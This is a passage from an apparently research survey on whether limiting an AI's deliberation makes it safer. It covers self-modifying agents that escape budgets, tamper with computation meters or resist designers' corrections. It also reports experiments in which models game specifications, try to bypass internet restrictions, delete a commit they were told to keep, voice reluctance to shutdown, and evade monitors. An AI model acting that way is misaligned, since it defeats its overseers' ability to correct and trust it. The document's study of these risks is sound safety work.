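In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it picks. Picking at random yields 1/2 on average, and always picking the larger yields 2/3. Picking the larger when both are above 1/2, and otherwise picking at random, yields 25/48, or about 0.52. (Armstrong prints 19/48, but his sum uses 1/3 as the average of the larger of two numbers above 1/2, when it should be 5/6.) If the agent's range is a narrow band around 25/48, this mixed rule is a good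 policy, and according to Armstrong it doesn't correspond to maximising any natural utility function.

An agent that avoids becoming one kind of maximiser could still become another. Armstrong notes that when nothing is uncertain, the agent could rewrite itself to maximise a new function that equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. If some uncertainty arose later, that successor would put endless effort into making sure it stayed inside the range.

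The design may not last either. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong imagines three actions worth 0, 4 and 11. One is removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two while keeping its expected utility between 4 and 6. Before the draw, it can commit to a choice for each possible draw, which gives an expected utility of 5. If it waits and is left with the actions worth 0 and 4, it can't get more than 4. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself in advance, as Sally did. In the comments on the post, Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and expects it will usually turn into something else very fast.

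He also concedes that the ceiling adds little safety, since the agent, like Heitzig's target-seeking agents, can bring its expected utility into its range by mixing an extreme plan with a useless one. An agent that can't rewrite itself may even avoid information, because learning more could move its expected utility out of the range. This is bad because the agent should be checking its plans for side effects.

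### Whether quantilizers are different

Quantilizers look more promising, but the sources disagree about them. According to Arbital, the key idea is that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer", or to build a stronger optimiser. Demski and Garrabrant think a quantilizer's successors are unlikely to be quantilizers, because it has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm.

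MIRI's argument for the optimistic view is that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand a decision to a maximiser if doing so is very improbable under the base distribution, even though it may be a good way to reach a threshold. Let r be the probability, under the base distribution, of an action that puts a maximiser in charge by any route. By the 1/q bound, the quantilizer takes such an action with probability at most r/q. If r is one in a million and q is 0.01, this probability is at most one in 10,000.

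The bound gives no protection when r, the share of ordinary actions that start a powerful optimiser, is large. Suppose the base distribution describes the work of software engineers, who call solvers, launch training runs and write scripts that try thousands of settings and keep the best. If 5% of those actions start a powerful optimiser and the proxy ranks that 5% highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will start one every time. An agent whose base distribution describes the work of office administrators might almost never do so.

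Arbital is therefore right about agents for which rewriting is rare compared with q, but the protection comes from that rarity and not from anything the agent values, as Demski and Garrabrant argue. This matters over a long period because a rewrite can be permanent. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of rewriting itself at each decision has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 decisions, compared with about 1% for an agent that imitates the base distribution.

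Small edits may be more dangerous than dramatic ones because they look ordinary. Suppose an agent picks at random from the top-ranked fraction q of ordinary actions, and one ordinary action in 1,000 halves q. A pickier successor should earn a higher proxy score, so assume the proxy ranks this edit above everything else. Starting from q = 0.01, the agent makes the edit with probability 0.1 at each decision. The first edit lowers q to 0.005 and doubles the probability to 0.2, and the next two raise it to 0.4 and then 0.8. After about 19 decisions on average, q has fallen to 0.0006 and the agent halves it every time from then on, even though each edit stayed within the bound that held when the agent made it.

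Part of the disagreement may also arise because the sources describe different designs. Taylor's quantilizer limits how probable each *action* can become, and handing over to a maximiser is a single action. Arbital describes an agent that limits how far it narrows the range of *outcomes*, compared with what would happen if it did nothing. Hiring a helper that made a one-in-a-billion outcome nearly certain would break this second limit, even if hiring helpers were ordinary. Limiting outcomes is a better basis for stability, but the agent has to predict what the helper will bring about, which is hard when the helper is the better planner.

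Arbital's *Other-izing* lists the general problem as open. The aim is to find a reflectively stable alternative to maximising and satisficing that an agent with limited computing power could follow. The page also lists a stable setting for mildness as desirable, which the example of the shrinking q lacks.

### The value of cheaper computation

Limits on deliberation itself create a more direct incentive. Let R(π) be the reward an agent expects from policy π, and N(π) the number of computations it expects to perform. With a price of c per computation, the policy is worth

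$$V_c(\pi) = R(\pi) - c\,N(\pi)$$

If the penalty on deliberation falls from c to c′, every policy gains (c − c′)N(π), which is never negative. The best policy under the new penalty is therefore worth at least as much as the best policy under the old one. An agent that deliberates at all gains from the lower penalty, even if it keeps the same policy.

In Neth's toy world, happiness is the proxy and each round of deliberation closes half of the remaining gap. If each round subtracts 0.2 from the agent's gain, the agent runs two rounds, which raise happiness by 0.94 and leave the agent 0.54 ahead. If each round subtracts only 0.1, two rounds leave the agent 0.74 ahead, and a third raises this to 0.79. But the third round also lowers the true objective from 6.17 to 5.65. The agent therefore has a reason to seek the smaller deduction, even though it makes its designers worse off.

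The agent does even better with computation that isn't counted against it. Suppose it uses one round to write a request to a helper, which then searches without limit and raises happiness to its maximum of about 4.25.

| Price per round | Net gain working alone | Net gain using the helper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent benefits from having the helper at every penalty on thinking in the table, and the advantage is largest at 0.5, where it exceeds 0.6. If the agent works alone, 0.5 is also the best of these penalties for the designers. With the helper, the true objective ends up at about 4.25 whatever the penalty. A higher penalty on the agent's own thinking can thus strengthen its reason to delegate, until the request itself is no longer worth making.

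A hard budget does not solve the problem, because a larger budget allows every plan that a smaller one does, and more, so the best available plan can't get worse as the budget grows. In the toy world, an agent with a budget of two rounds would gain 0.16 from a third, and 0.31 from spending one of its two rounds on a request to the helper. A penalty of 0.2 per round also leads the agent to use two rounds, but the helper is then worth 0.51. The incentive is weaker under the budget because the agent saves nothing by thinking less.

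An agent has a reason to escape its budget only where the budget makes a difference, so the incentive nearly vanishes when the budget is loose. With ten rounds allowed, an eleventh would add only 0.0006 to happiness. But by then the agent has pushed the proxy almost to its maximum, and the budget no longer protects anyone.

A computation budget has the practical advantage that something outside the agent can enforce it, such as an operating system that stops the program after a set time. An agent that seeks more computation can then get it only by changing that system or finding computation the system doesn't count. Whether real agents do this is an empirical question.

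### Goals that last and limits that don't

An agent that can change its limits may still have a reason not to. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts this argument in mathematical terms. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time.

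What it does with this freedom depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best policy is to install a function that always returns 1. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this, and afterwards it has no reason to play well.
- An *ignorant* agent predicts the future as if its present policy will stay in place. It is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident.
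- A *realistic* agent predicts how a modification will change its later behaviour and scores the result with its present utility function.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will provably choose equally good actions, judged by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. The chess program, if realistic, would leave its utility function alone because a version of itself with guaranteed utility would win fewer games.

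The result helps with a price on computation only if the price is part of what the agent values. In the toy world, suppose the agent could lower the price in its successor's utility function from 0.2 to 0.1. The successor would run three rounds. Its present self still counts each round as a loss of 0.2, so it values the result at 0.49, less than the 0.54 it gets by leaving the price alone. (The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes that utility depends only on the agent's actions in the world and its observations. The reasoning is the same, however.)

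If the penalty for computation is imposed from outside, as a bill or a deduction from reward, the agent gains by lowering it and has every reason to do so. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out a chess program tampering with the chessboard software so that it reports wins. Likewise, it would not rule out an agent tampering with the meter that counts its computations. If the penalty covers only the agent's own thinking, the agent could also leave the penalty intact and avoid the limit by having a helper think for it.

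Budgets, thresholds and selectivity caps usually restrict how an agent pursues its goal without being part of its utility function. One of Armstrong's readers compared such an agent to an honest man who wants only money and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes. Everitt and colleagues describe a close parallel in exploration, where an agent sometimes tries actions that look second-best in order to learn. Exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. A budget that lowers expected utility would give the agent the same motive to remove it. The reasoning that leads an agent to keep its goal therefore works against any limit that the goal doesn't include.

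Writing the limit into the goal also has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If the designers discover that they set the penalty for deliberation too low, the agent has a reason to stop them from raising it.

They also don't penalise every self-modification, since some are useful, such as one that speeds up the program and leaves its behaviour essentially the same. But if the budget is in seconds, even a speed-up loosens the limit, because code that runs twice as fast can examine twice as many plans before time runs out. A budget that counts plans would avoid that particular problem.

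### When the agent makes mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation, which an agent with limited deliberation can't be expected to achieve. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies what happens when the agent makes small mistakes. The paper's ε-optimizer chooses actions whose expected future utility is within ε of the best possible. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and utility t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so an agent's total expected utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

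If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss of future utility, measured from step t onwards, can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent's initial choice can be wrong by at most ε, so γ^(t−1)δ can't exceed ε, and δ can't exceed ε/γ^(t−1). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows like this:

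| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. In their example, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The agent takes the good action for 66 steps, replacing itself each time with a slightly different successor, and then becomes an agent that takes the bad action for ever. Judged from the start, the loss is so far off that it counts for less than 0.01, so the agent still qualifies as nearly perfect even though it eventually earns nothing.

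An agent that can't rewrite itself would not deteriorate in this way if its decision procedure stayed within ε of the best choice in every situation. Self-modification removes that guarantee because the error bound applies to the first program but may not apply to its successors. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the maximum loss rises to 100, but the agent doesn't reach it until about step 918.

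Other imperfections don't compound. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for the same figures. If its predictions are wrong by up to ε at each step, the bound is about 1.65. Such an agent never makes a modification that looks worse by its own standards, so small errors in its knowledge have only small effects. But the utility result, like Russell and Subramanian's 2ε bound, does not cover a proxy with a few enormous errors.

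This comparison bears on limited deliberation because a tight limit is likely to cause mistakes in choosing actions, the kind that can compound. But ε measures error, not computation, and the theorem provides no way to convert a computation budget into an amount of error. A budget of 1,000 steps might produce no error on an easy problem and a very large error on a hard one. The loss is also measured by the agent's own utility function. If that function is a poor proxy for what the designers want, an agent that gets worse at pursuing it could leave them better or worse off.

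The bound describes the worst case and rests on the severe assumptions that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at every step and that no human ever corrects it. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly, but they rule out a guarantee based only on the agent's initial error being small.

They also point out that an agent that knew about its own mistakes might be more reluctant to modify itself, but its thinking about those mistakes would be subject to the same error. Human correction is a more dependable way to stop the growth. If people restored the original program every 20 steps, and it was again within 0.01 of the best choice each time, the bound in the example would never rise above 0.074. People would have to be able to restore the program even if the modified agent had acquired a reason to stop them.

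## Experiments that vary how long language models reason

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model fixing a program might write a few thousand tokens in which it guesses at the cause, rejects the guess and tries another before it changes the code. The model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so the writing is part of the computation that leads to the action. Shortening the chain of thought therefore limits the model's deliberation, except for any planning it does without writing. Many developers offer a reasoning-effort setting, which runs from "none" or "low" up to "max", so researchers can give one model the same task at several levels of effort and count how often it misbehaves at each.

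### What an effort setting does

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the label "effort" covers several mechanisms. Qwen3 has a budget in the strict sense, because the software interrupts its reasoning at a set limit. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, learned its effort levels through training that penalised each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss was trained to respond to a keyword in its instructions. A result about "low effort" may therefore reflect a cap in one model and trained behaviour in another.

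Sun and colleagues ran eight models and found that the effort setting multiplies the computation a model uses more than it caps it. On coding tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. An agent that followed the stopping rule from the theory of deliberation would use little extra computation on such tasks, but these models still use more.

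### Set budgets and naturally long answers

Experimenters can set how long a model reasons, or they can let the model choose and compare the answers it gives after short and long reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. To set the length, they put a token budget in the prompt or used the models' built-in reasoning levels, and the models followed the requested budgets loosely. To study natural length, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning.

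One of their tests is a trivial counting question with distractions. The prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning, whether the model or the experimenters set the length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when it chose the length itself, but showed no such fall when the experimenters set it.

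Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar split in how consistent a model's errors are. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two models each answer two yes-or-no questions many times, scoring 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and each is right half the time overall. The first is always right on one question and always wrong on the other, so its variance and incoherence are both 0. The second gets each question right half the time, at random. Its squared bias and its variance are both 0.25 on each question, so its incoherence is 0.5.

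Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, the models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Difficulty could explain this, because models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at that question's median length. The longer answers were still much more incoherent, although about as accurate. Raising the reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

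| Test | Experimenters raise the budget | Model's own longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with five distractions (DeepSeek R1) | No clear change in accuracy | Accuracy falls from 70% to 30% |
| Logic puzzles (several models) | Mixed | Accuracy falls |
| Science questions (incoherence) | Slightly less in most models | Much more |

Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but attempts can still differ, because a model that makes a mistake may write more as it tries to correct it. In the logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that the shortest answers worked through the clues in order, while the longest kept testing new hypotheses and expressing doubt about earlier deductions.

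Such comparisons can mislead anyone who uses them to justify a cap on reasoning. Suppose seven in ten attempts go smoothly, take 1,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time, while the other three get stuck, run to 5,000 tokens and are right 40% of the time. A cap at 1,000 tokens would leave those three stuck and force the model to guess. If its guesses are right 25% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 70.5%. A system could make better use of length as a warning, handing the task to a person when the reasoning runs unusually long, much as the mail sorter sent unfinished letters to a reject bin.

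Inconsistent errors are also a different danger from exploiting a faulty proxy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the objectives in their tests were well specified, and they worry that bias from a badly specified objective would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether more reasoning helps a model find exploits.

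### Specification gaming at high and low effort

The most direct test of how reasoning length affects specification gaming is in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to summarise some articles, but one file is empty and the scoring script only checks the format of each answer, so the model can game the setting by inventing a summary. In another, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can log sales that don't count. In the coding settings, one test expects a wrong output, so only incorrect code can pass all the tests.

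For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other models used their built-in effort settings. All six models gamed more often at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped in three cases. If effort made no difference and the results were independent, all six would rise about one time in 64. The results are not fully independent, because every model faced the same eight settings, but effort probably has a real effect, at least in these settings. The effect was largest in OpenAI's models.

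Results varied a lot around the average. Every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. With more reasoning effort, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered beforehand that reasoning might reduce gaming by giving a model that games on impulse a chance to reconsider, or increase it by helping a model work out what the scorer rewards. The results suggest that both happen, depending on the model and the task.

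They also tested the Claude models with no reasoning. This setting had the highest rate of gaming, or tied for the highest, in both models, though it should have been the safest if deliberation were the cause. A small amount of reasoning led to less gaming than either a lot or none, so a designer who turns reasoning off entirely could increase gaming. This fits the earlier point that an agent that already knows an exploit can use it with hardly any computation.

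A model's training seems to matter more than how long it thinks afterwards, and limiting its effort does not remove habits the training created. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was produced by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning, and the rise was at least 56% in the other three. On average, the rate rose by 43% in settings without coding and by 301% in coding settings. Some of this increase reflects ability, since the first models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have anything to game.

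Changing the instructions also helped. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Explicitly forbidding the exploit brought invalid sales close to zero, but this requires somebody to know the exploit in advance, which limiting deliberation does not. Both instructions had smaller effects in the coding settings.

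### Agents that look up the answer

Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect of reasoning effort in their agent experiments on SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs faults in real software projects. The original test environment included each project's history, which could contain the change that had fixed the fault. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest.

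Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. The agent still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and on 68.2% at the highest, but the restrictions blocked every attempt. Its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% in the original environment to 59.1% in the corrected one, so part of the apparent improvement in problem solving probably came from retrieving answers.

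This is the best evidence in these experiments for limiting deliberation. Going from the highest effort to low cut the lookup attempts by 87%. Usefulness would fall by a larger proportion only if low effort solved fewer than about 8% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% at the highest effort. That seems unlikely, since Sun and colleagues say that low effort often reaches a passing solution directly and with little computation.

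It is less clear how much harm the limit prevented. Looking up a published fix defeats the purpose of a test of problem solving, but it isn't obviously misconduct. A human engineer might do the same, and an employer might welcome the persistence. The experiment shows that more effort changes the kind of plan an agent tries, which the case for a limit depends on, but it doesn't show that the new plans are generally harmful.

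More effort also brought more checking. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose between its lowest and highest effort, from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The checks did not always test the right thing. On a task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve. The lower-effort run passed. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it is an example of the overzealous plan that safety researchers worry about.

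Raising effort near the top of the scale sometimes brought no benefit. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high effort. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level, so some of these changes are due to chance. They recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

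Giving an agent more time to think only after it fails a check is a sensible way to save money, but its value as a safety measure depends entirely on the check. In the coding settings with a wrong test, an agent that wrote correct code at low effort would fail, and the system would then give it much more time to think about how to pass. The policy reserves the most deliberation for tasks the agent couldn't pass the first time, which will always include the impossible ones, where cheating is the only way to pass.

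### Fewer reasoning tokens, more calls

Turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily reduce the work an agent does. An agent calls a model repeatedly, and at each call the model reads what has happened so far and decides what to do next. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. The tasks cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning, because the model had to reread the growing history at each call.

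A budget that counted only reasoning tokens would count this agent as doing no deliberation, even though it was using more computation than before. Some of its extra calls presumably served the same purpose as reasoning, such as opening a file to check a guess. But an agent that tries things out is also acting on its surroundings. A failed experiment does no damage in a test environment, but trying a command on a company's live database to see what happens could be much more harmful than thinking about it first.

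The number of calls can also rise at high effort. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-sol went from an average of 14.7 calls to 28.4 as effort increased. A designer who wants to limit an agent's total deliberation would therefore have to cap calls as well as tokens, and accept that the agent may fail some tasks it would have finished without the cap.

### Self-preservation and honesty

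Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about behaviour that might matter in advanced AI. One set is about how the model feels about people switching it off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most. The rate rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek R1.

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4 is weak evidence about reasoning in general. Gema and colleagues picked out this set because its trends were clear, and most of the others were flat or noisy. With 15 sets and several models, a few clear trends would probably turn up by chance. The questions also measure what a model says rather than what it does. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preferences when it did no reasoning, but after long reasoning it described a reluctance to stop, while often doubting whether the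 feeling was real. An overseer might prefer the second answer, since the flat denial could be a stock phrase.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that models were more likely to be honest when they reasoned before choosing, and that longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. The models faced dilemmas in which telling the truth meant losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. The models had to choose either at once or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. When they chose at once, they already favoured the honest option about 80% of the time.

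The models' reasoning texts don't support the obvious explanation that the models persuade themselves to be honest. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from a set of these texts and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were right 97% of the time when the original model went on to recommend honesty, but only 53% of the time when it went on to recommend deception, which is about as good as guessing. Rewording the question, sampling another answer or adding noise to the network's activations often turned a deceptive choice into an honest one, but rarely did the reverse. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning repeatedly disturbs the model, which then tends to settle on its most stable answer, and that in these models the most stable answer is the honest one.

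If they are right, more reasoning should help a well-behaved model and could harm a badly trained one, whose stable answer might be the dishonest one. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) partly tested this in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained three small models on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples of reward hacking. They also built a detector that estimates how closely a model's internal activations resemble those of a version trained entirely on hacking. They compared the detector's estimates when a model answered directly with those when it first wrote between 64 and 512 tokens of reasoning.

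In the Llama and Falcon models trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, writing out reasoning strengthened the hacking signal. In Qwen, the signal rose less or fell. In models with no hacking in their training data, it stayed low however long they reasoned. When half or more of the examples were hacks, the signal was already high and had little room to rise.

The detector measures a resemblance, however, so a stronger signal doesn't establish that the model cheated more often. Wilhelm and colleagues also averaged the readings over the reasoning text in one condition and over the answer in the other, so part of the difference might come from the kind of text. The timing of the signal suggests that a cap would help some models less than others. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and then faded, but it grew towards the end of Qwen's, so stopping early would cut off the reasoning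 with the strongest signal only in Qwen.

Requiring a model to deliberate can also make it more likely to fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that were tempted over many turns to abandon a commitment. It reports that the odds of failure were 10% higher when agents had to question themselves first than when they could choose whether to. This effect is small. If 20% of agents failed when deliberation was optional, about 21.6% would fail when it was compulsory. With compulsory deliberation, the agents that failed gave somewhat more cost-benefit reasons and fewer impulsive ones, so the extra thought seems to have changed how they justified their behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

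### Resisting attacks and following rules

Much of the evidence in favour of longer reasoning concerns a different threat, in which a person tries to trick the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer when attacked with adversarial prompts. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The models had received no special training against these attacks.

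Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models whose reasoning they forced to a set length. But when the attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models steadily less robust. A likely reason is that the attacker needs only one useful passage. If every 100 tokens of reasoning have a 1% chance of containing one, the chance is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and about 63% for 10,000. Hiding the reasoning from users reduces this risk, but Wu and Xiang point out that an attacker may still be able to extract it or influence the tools that the model calls while it reasons.

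*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation adds the most protection to models that are already robust, because they have learned to apply safety instructions to inputs like those in the attack. Capping a robust model's reasoning could therefore remove more protection than capping a less robust model's.

Some attacks scatter the parts of a harmful aim through a long document, so the model must piece them together before it can refuse. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the share of safe responses to such attacks was 27.0% at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. With the shortest inputs, it was 72%, 91% and 92%. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning but increased the share of safe responses less than going from low to medium. A designer could perhaps accept medium effort here,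 but limiting the model to low effort would leave it open to most of these attacks.

Longer reasoning similarly helps more when rules are complicated. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether a model can apply a written content policy to new cases. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting made little difference when the rules were independent. It added 5.5 points to the score when the rules depended on one another, and 14.5 points when the policy used an unfamiliar framework. A model with too little time to work through its rules will break some of them without intending to game them.

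More reasoning does not help when a model has misread what people want from it. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents receive reports of bugs that don't exist and should leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort, and 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% at the three higher levels. The rise is smaller than the uncertainty of about 7 points either way, and smaller than the gain from changing the prompt. The agents needed to be told that doing nothing was acceptable, much as Nishimura-Gasparian's models gamed less once they had permission to skip an impossible task.

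These findings are compatible with the gaming results. Extra reasoning helps a model recognise a disguised attack or apply a difficult rule, but it also helps the model notice that a scoring script checks only the format. An agent that takes instructions from strangers and has a reliable objective probably needs more reasoning, while one in a closed environment with a poor objective might be safer with less. Many real agents both take instructions from strangers and have poor objectives, so a single reasoning limit for the whole system may reduce one risk while increasing the other.

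### How effort affects monitoring

A model's written reasoning also gives overseers their best view of what it is doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues had a second model, the monitor, predict from an agent's output whether the agent had a particular property, such as having cheated. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.76, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

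Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought generally led to higher monitoring scores across 24 test environments. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. Monitoring was quite unreliable when the reasoning was short or absent. A cap on reasoning tokens could therefore remove much of the evidence people would need to discover that the cap wasn't working.

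Longer reasoning may reveal misbehaviour without reducing it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes tests in which models see a cue indicating which answer somebody prefers. When the larger gpt-oss model followed an explicit cue from the user, its reasoning showed this 15% of the time at low effort, 60% at medium and 82% at high. It followed the cue about as often at each level. If it did so on 40% of questions, for example, the share of questions on which it followed the cue without showing it would fall from 34% at low effort to about 7% at high. Some of this gain may arise because a longer text gives the judge more chances to find an admission.

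*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found similar associations in Qwen3-4B, using eight methods of changing the reasoning. Under methods that produced longer responses, the model openly mentioned the misleading cues more often (a correlation of 0.63) and showed less apparent scheming (−0.63). The methods differ in more than length, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of a budget. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) instead examined training models to reason briefly, and found that this mostly preserved monitorability.

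Designers have to weigh this loss of visibility against any reduction in gaming. Suppose an agent games 10% of its tasks at low effort and the monitor detects 40% of those cases, so 6% of all tasks contain unnoticed gaming. At high effort the agent games 12% of its tasks, but the monitor detects 80% of cases, so the unnoticed share falls to 2.4%. High effort is safer here, provided that somebody acts on the monitor's warnings before the damage is done. Where harm is immediate and irreversible, the lower rate of gaming at low effort matters more.

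A designer who wants a less capable agent could use a smaller model and let it reason at length, instead of capping its tokens. This may be a better compromise because it would preserve the written reasoning that a cap removes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a small model at high reasoning effort can roughly match a larger one at low effort, and is easier to monitor. The operator uses more computation and loses a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

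Operators who need short reasoning can recover some of the missing information afterwards. Guan and colleagues asked agents follow-up questions about what they had done and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. This improved detection, especially at low reasoning effort. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, because the agents revealed more in their reasoning.

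## Experiments that train a limit into a model

An operator who sets a model to low effort can raise the setting later. A limit applied during training might last longer, because training changes the model itself. Developers usually cap the length of answers during reinforcement learning to save money, so studies of the cap's effects also show whether a model continues to limit its deliberation once the cap is removed.

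### A token cap that outlasts training

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on mathematics problems under a token cap. A program gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong answer or one still unfinished at the cap. They then tested the models with larger limits on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The table compares each trained model with its base model, which is the same model before this training. Accuracy differences are in percentage points, and lengths are average tokens per answer at the largest limit.

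| Model and training cap | Accuracy difference at the cap | At the largest limit tested | Length, base | Length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4k | +34.8 | −30.2 (64k) | 27,300 | 5,000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 (64k) | 27,300 | 6,200 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 (16k) | 6,900 | 1,100 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 (16k) | 6,900 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 (16k) | 6,100 | 1,000 |
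| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 (16k) | 6,100 | 2,000 |

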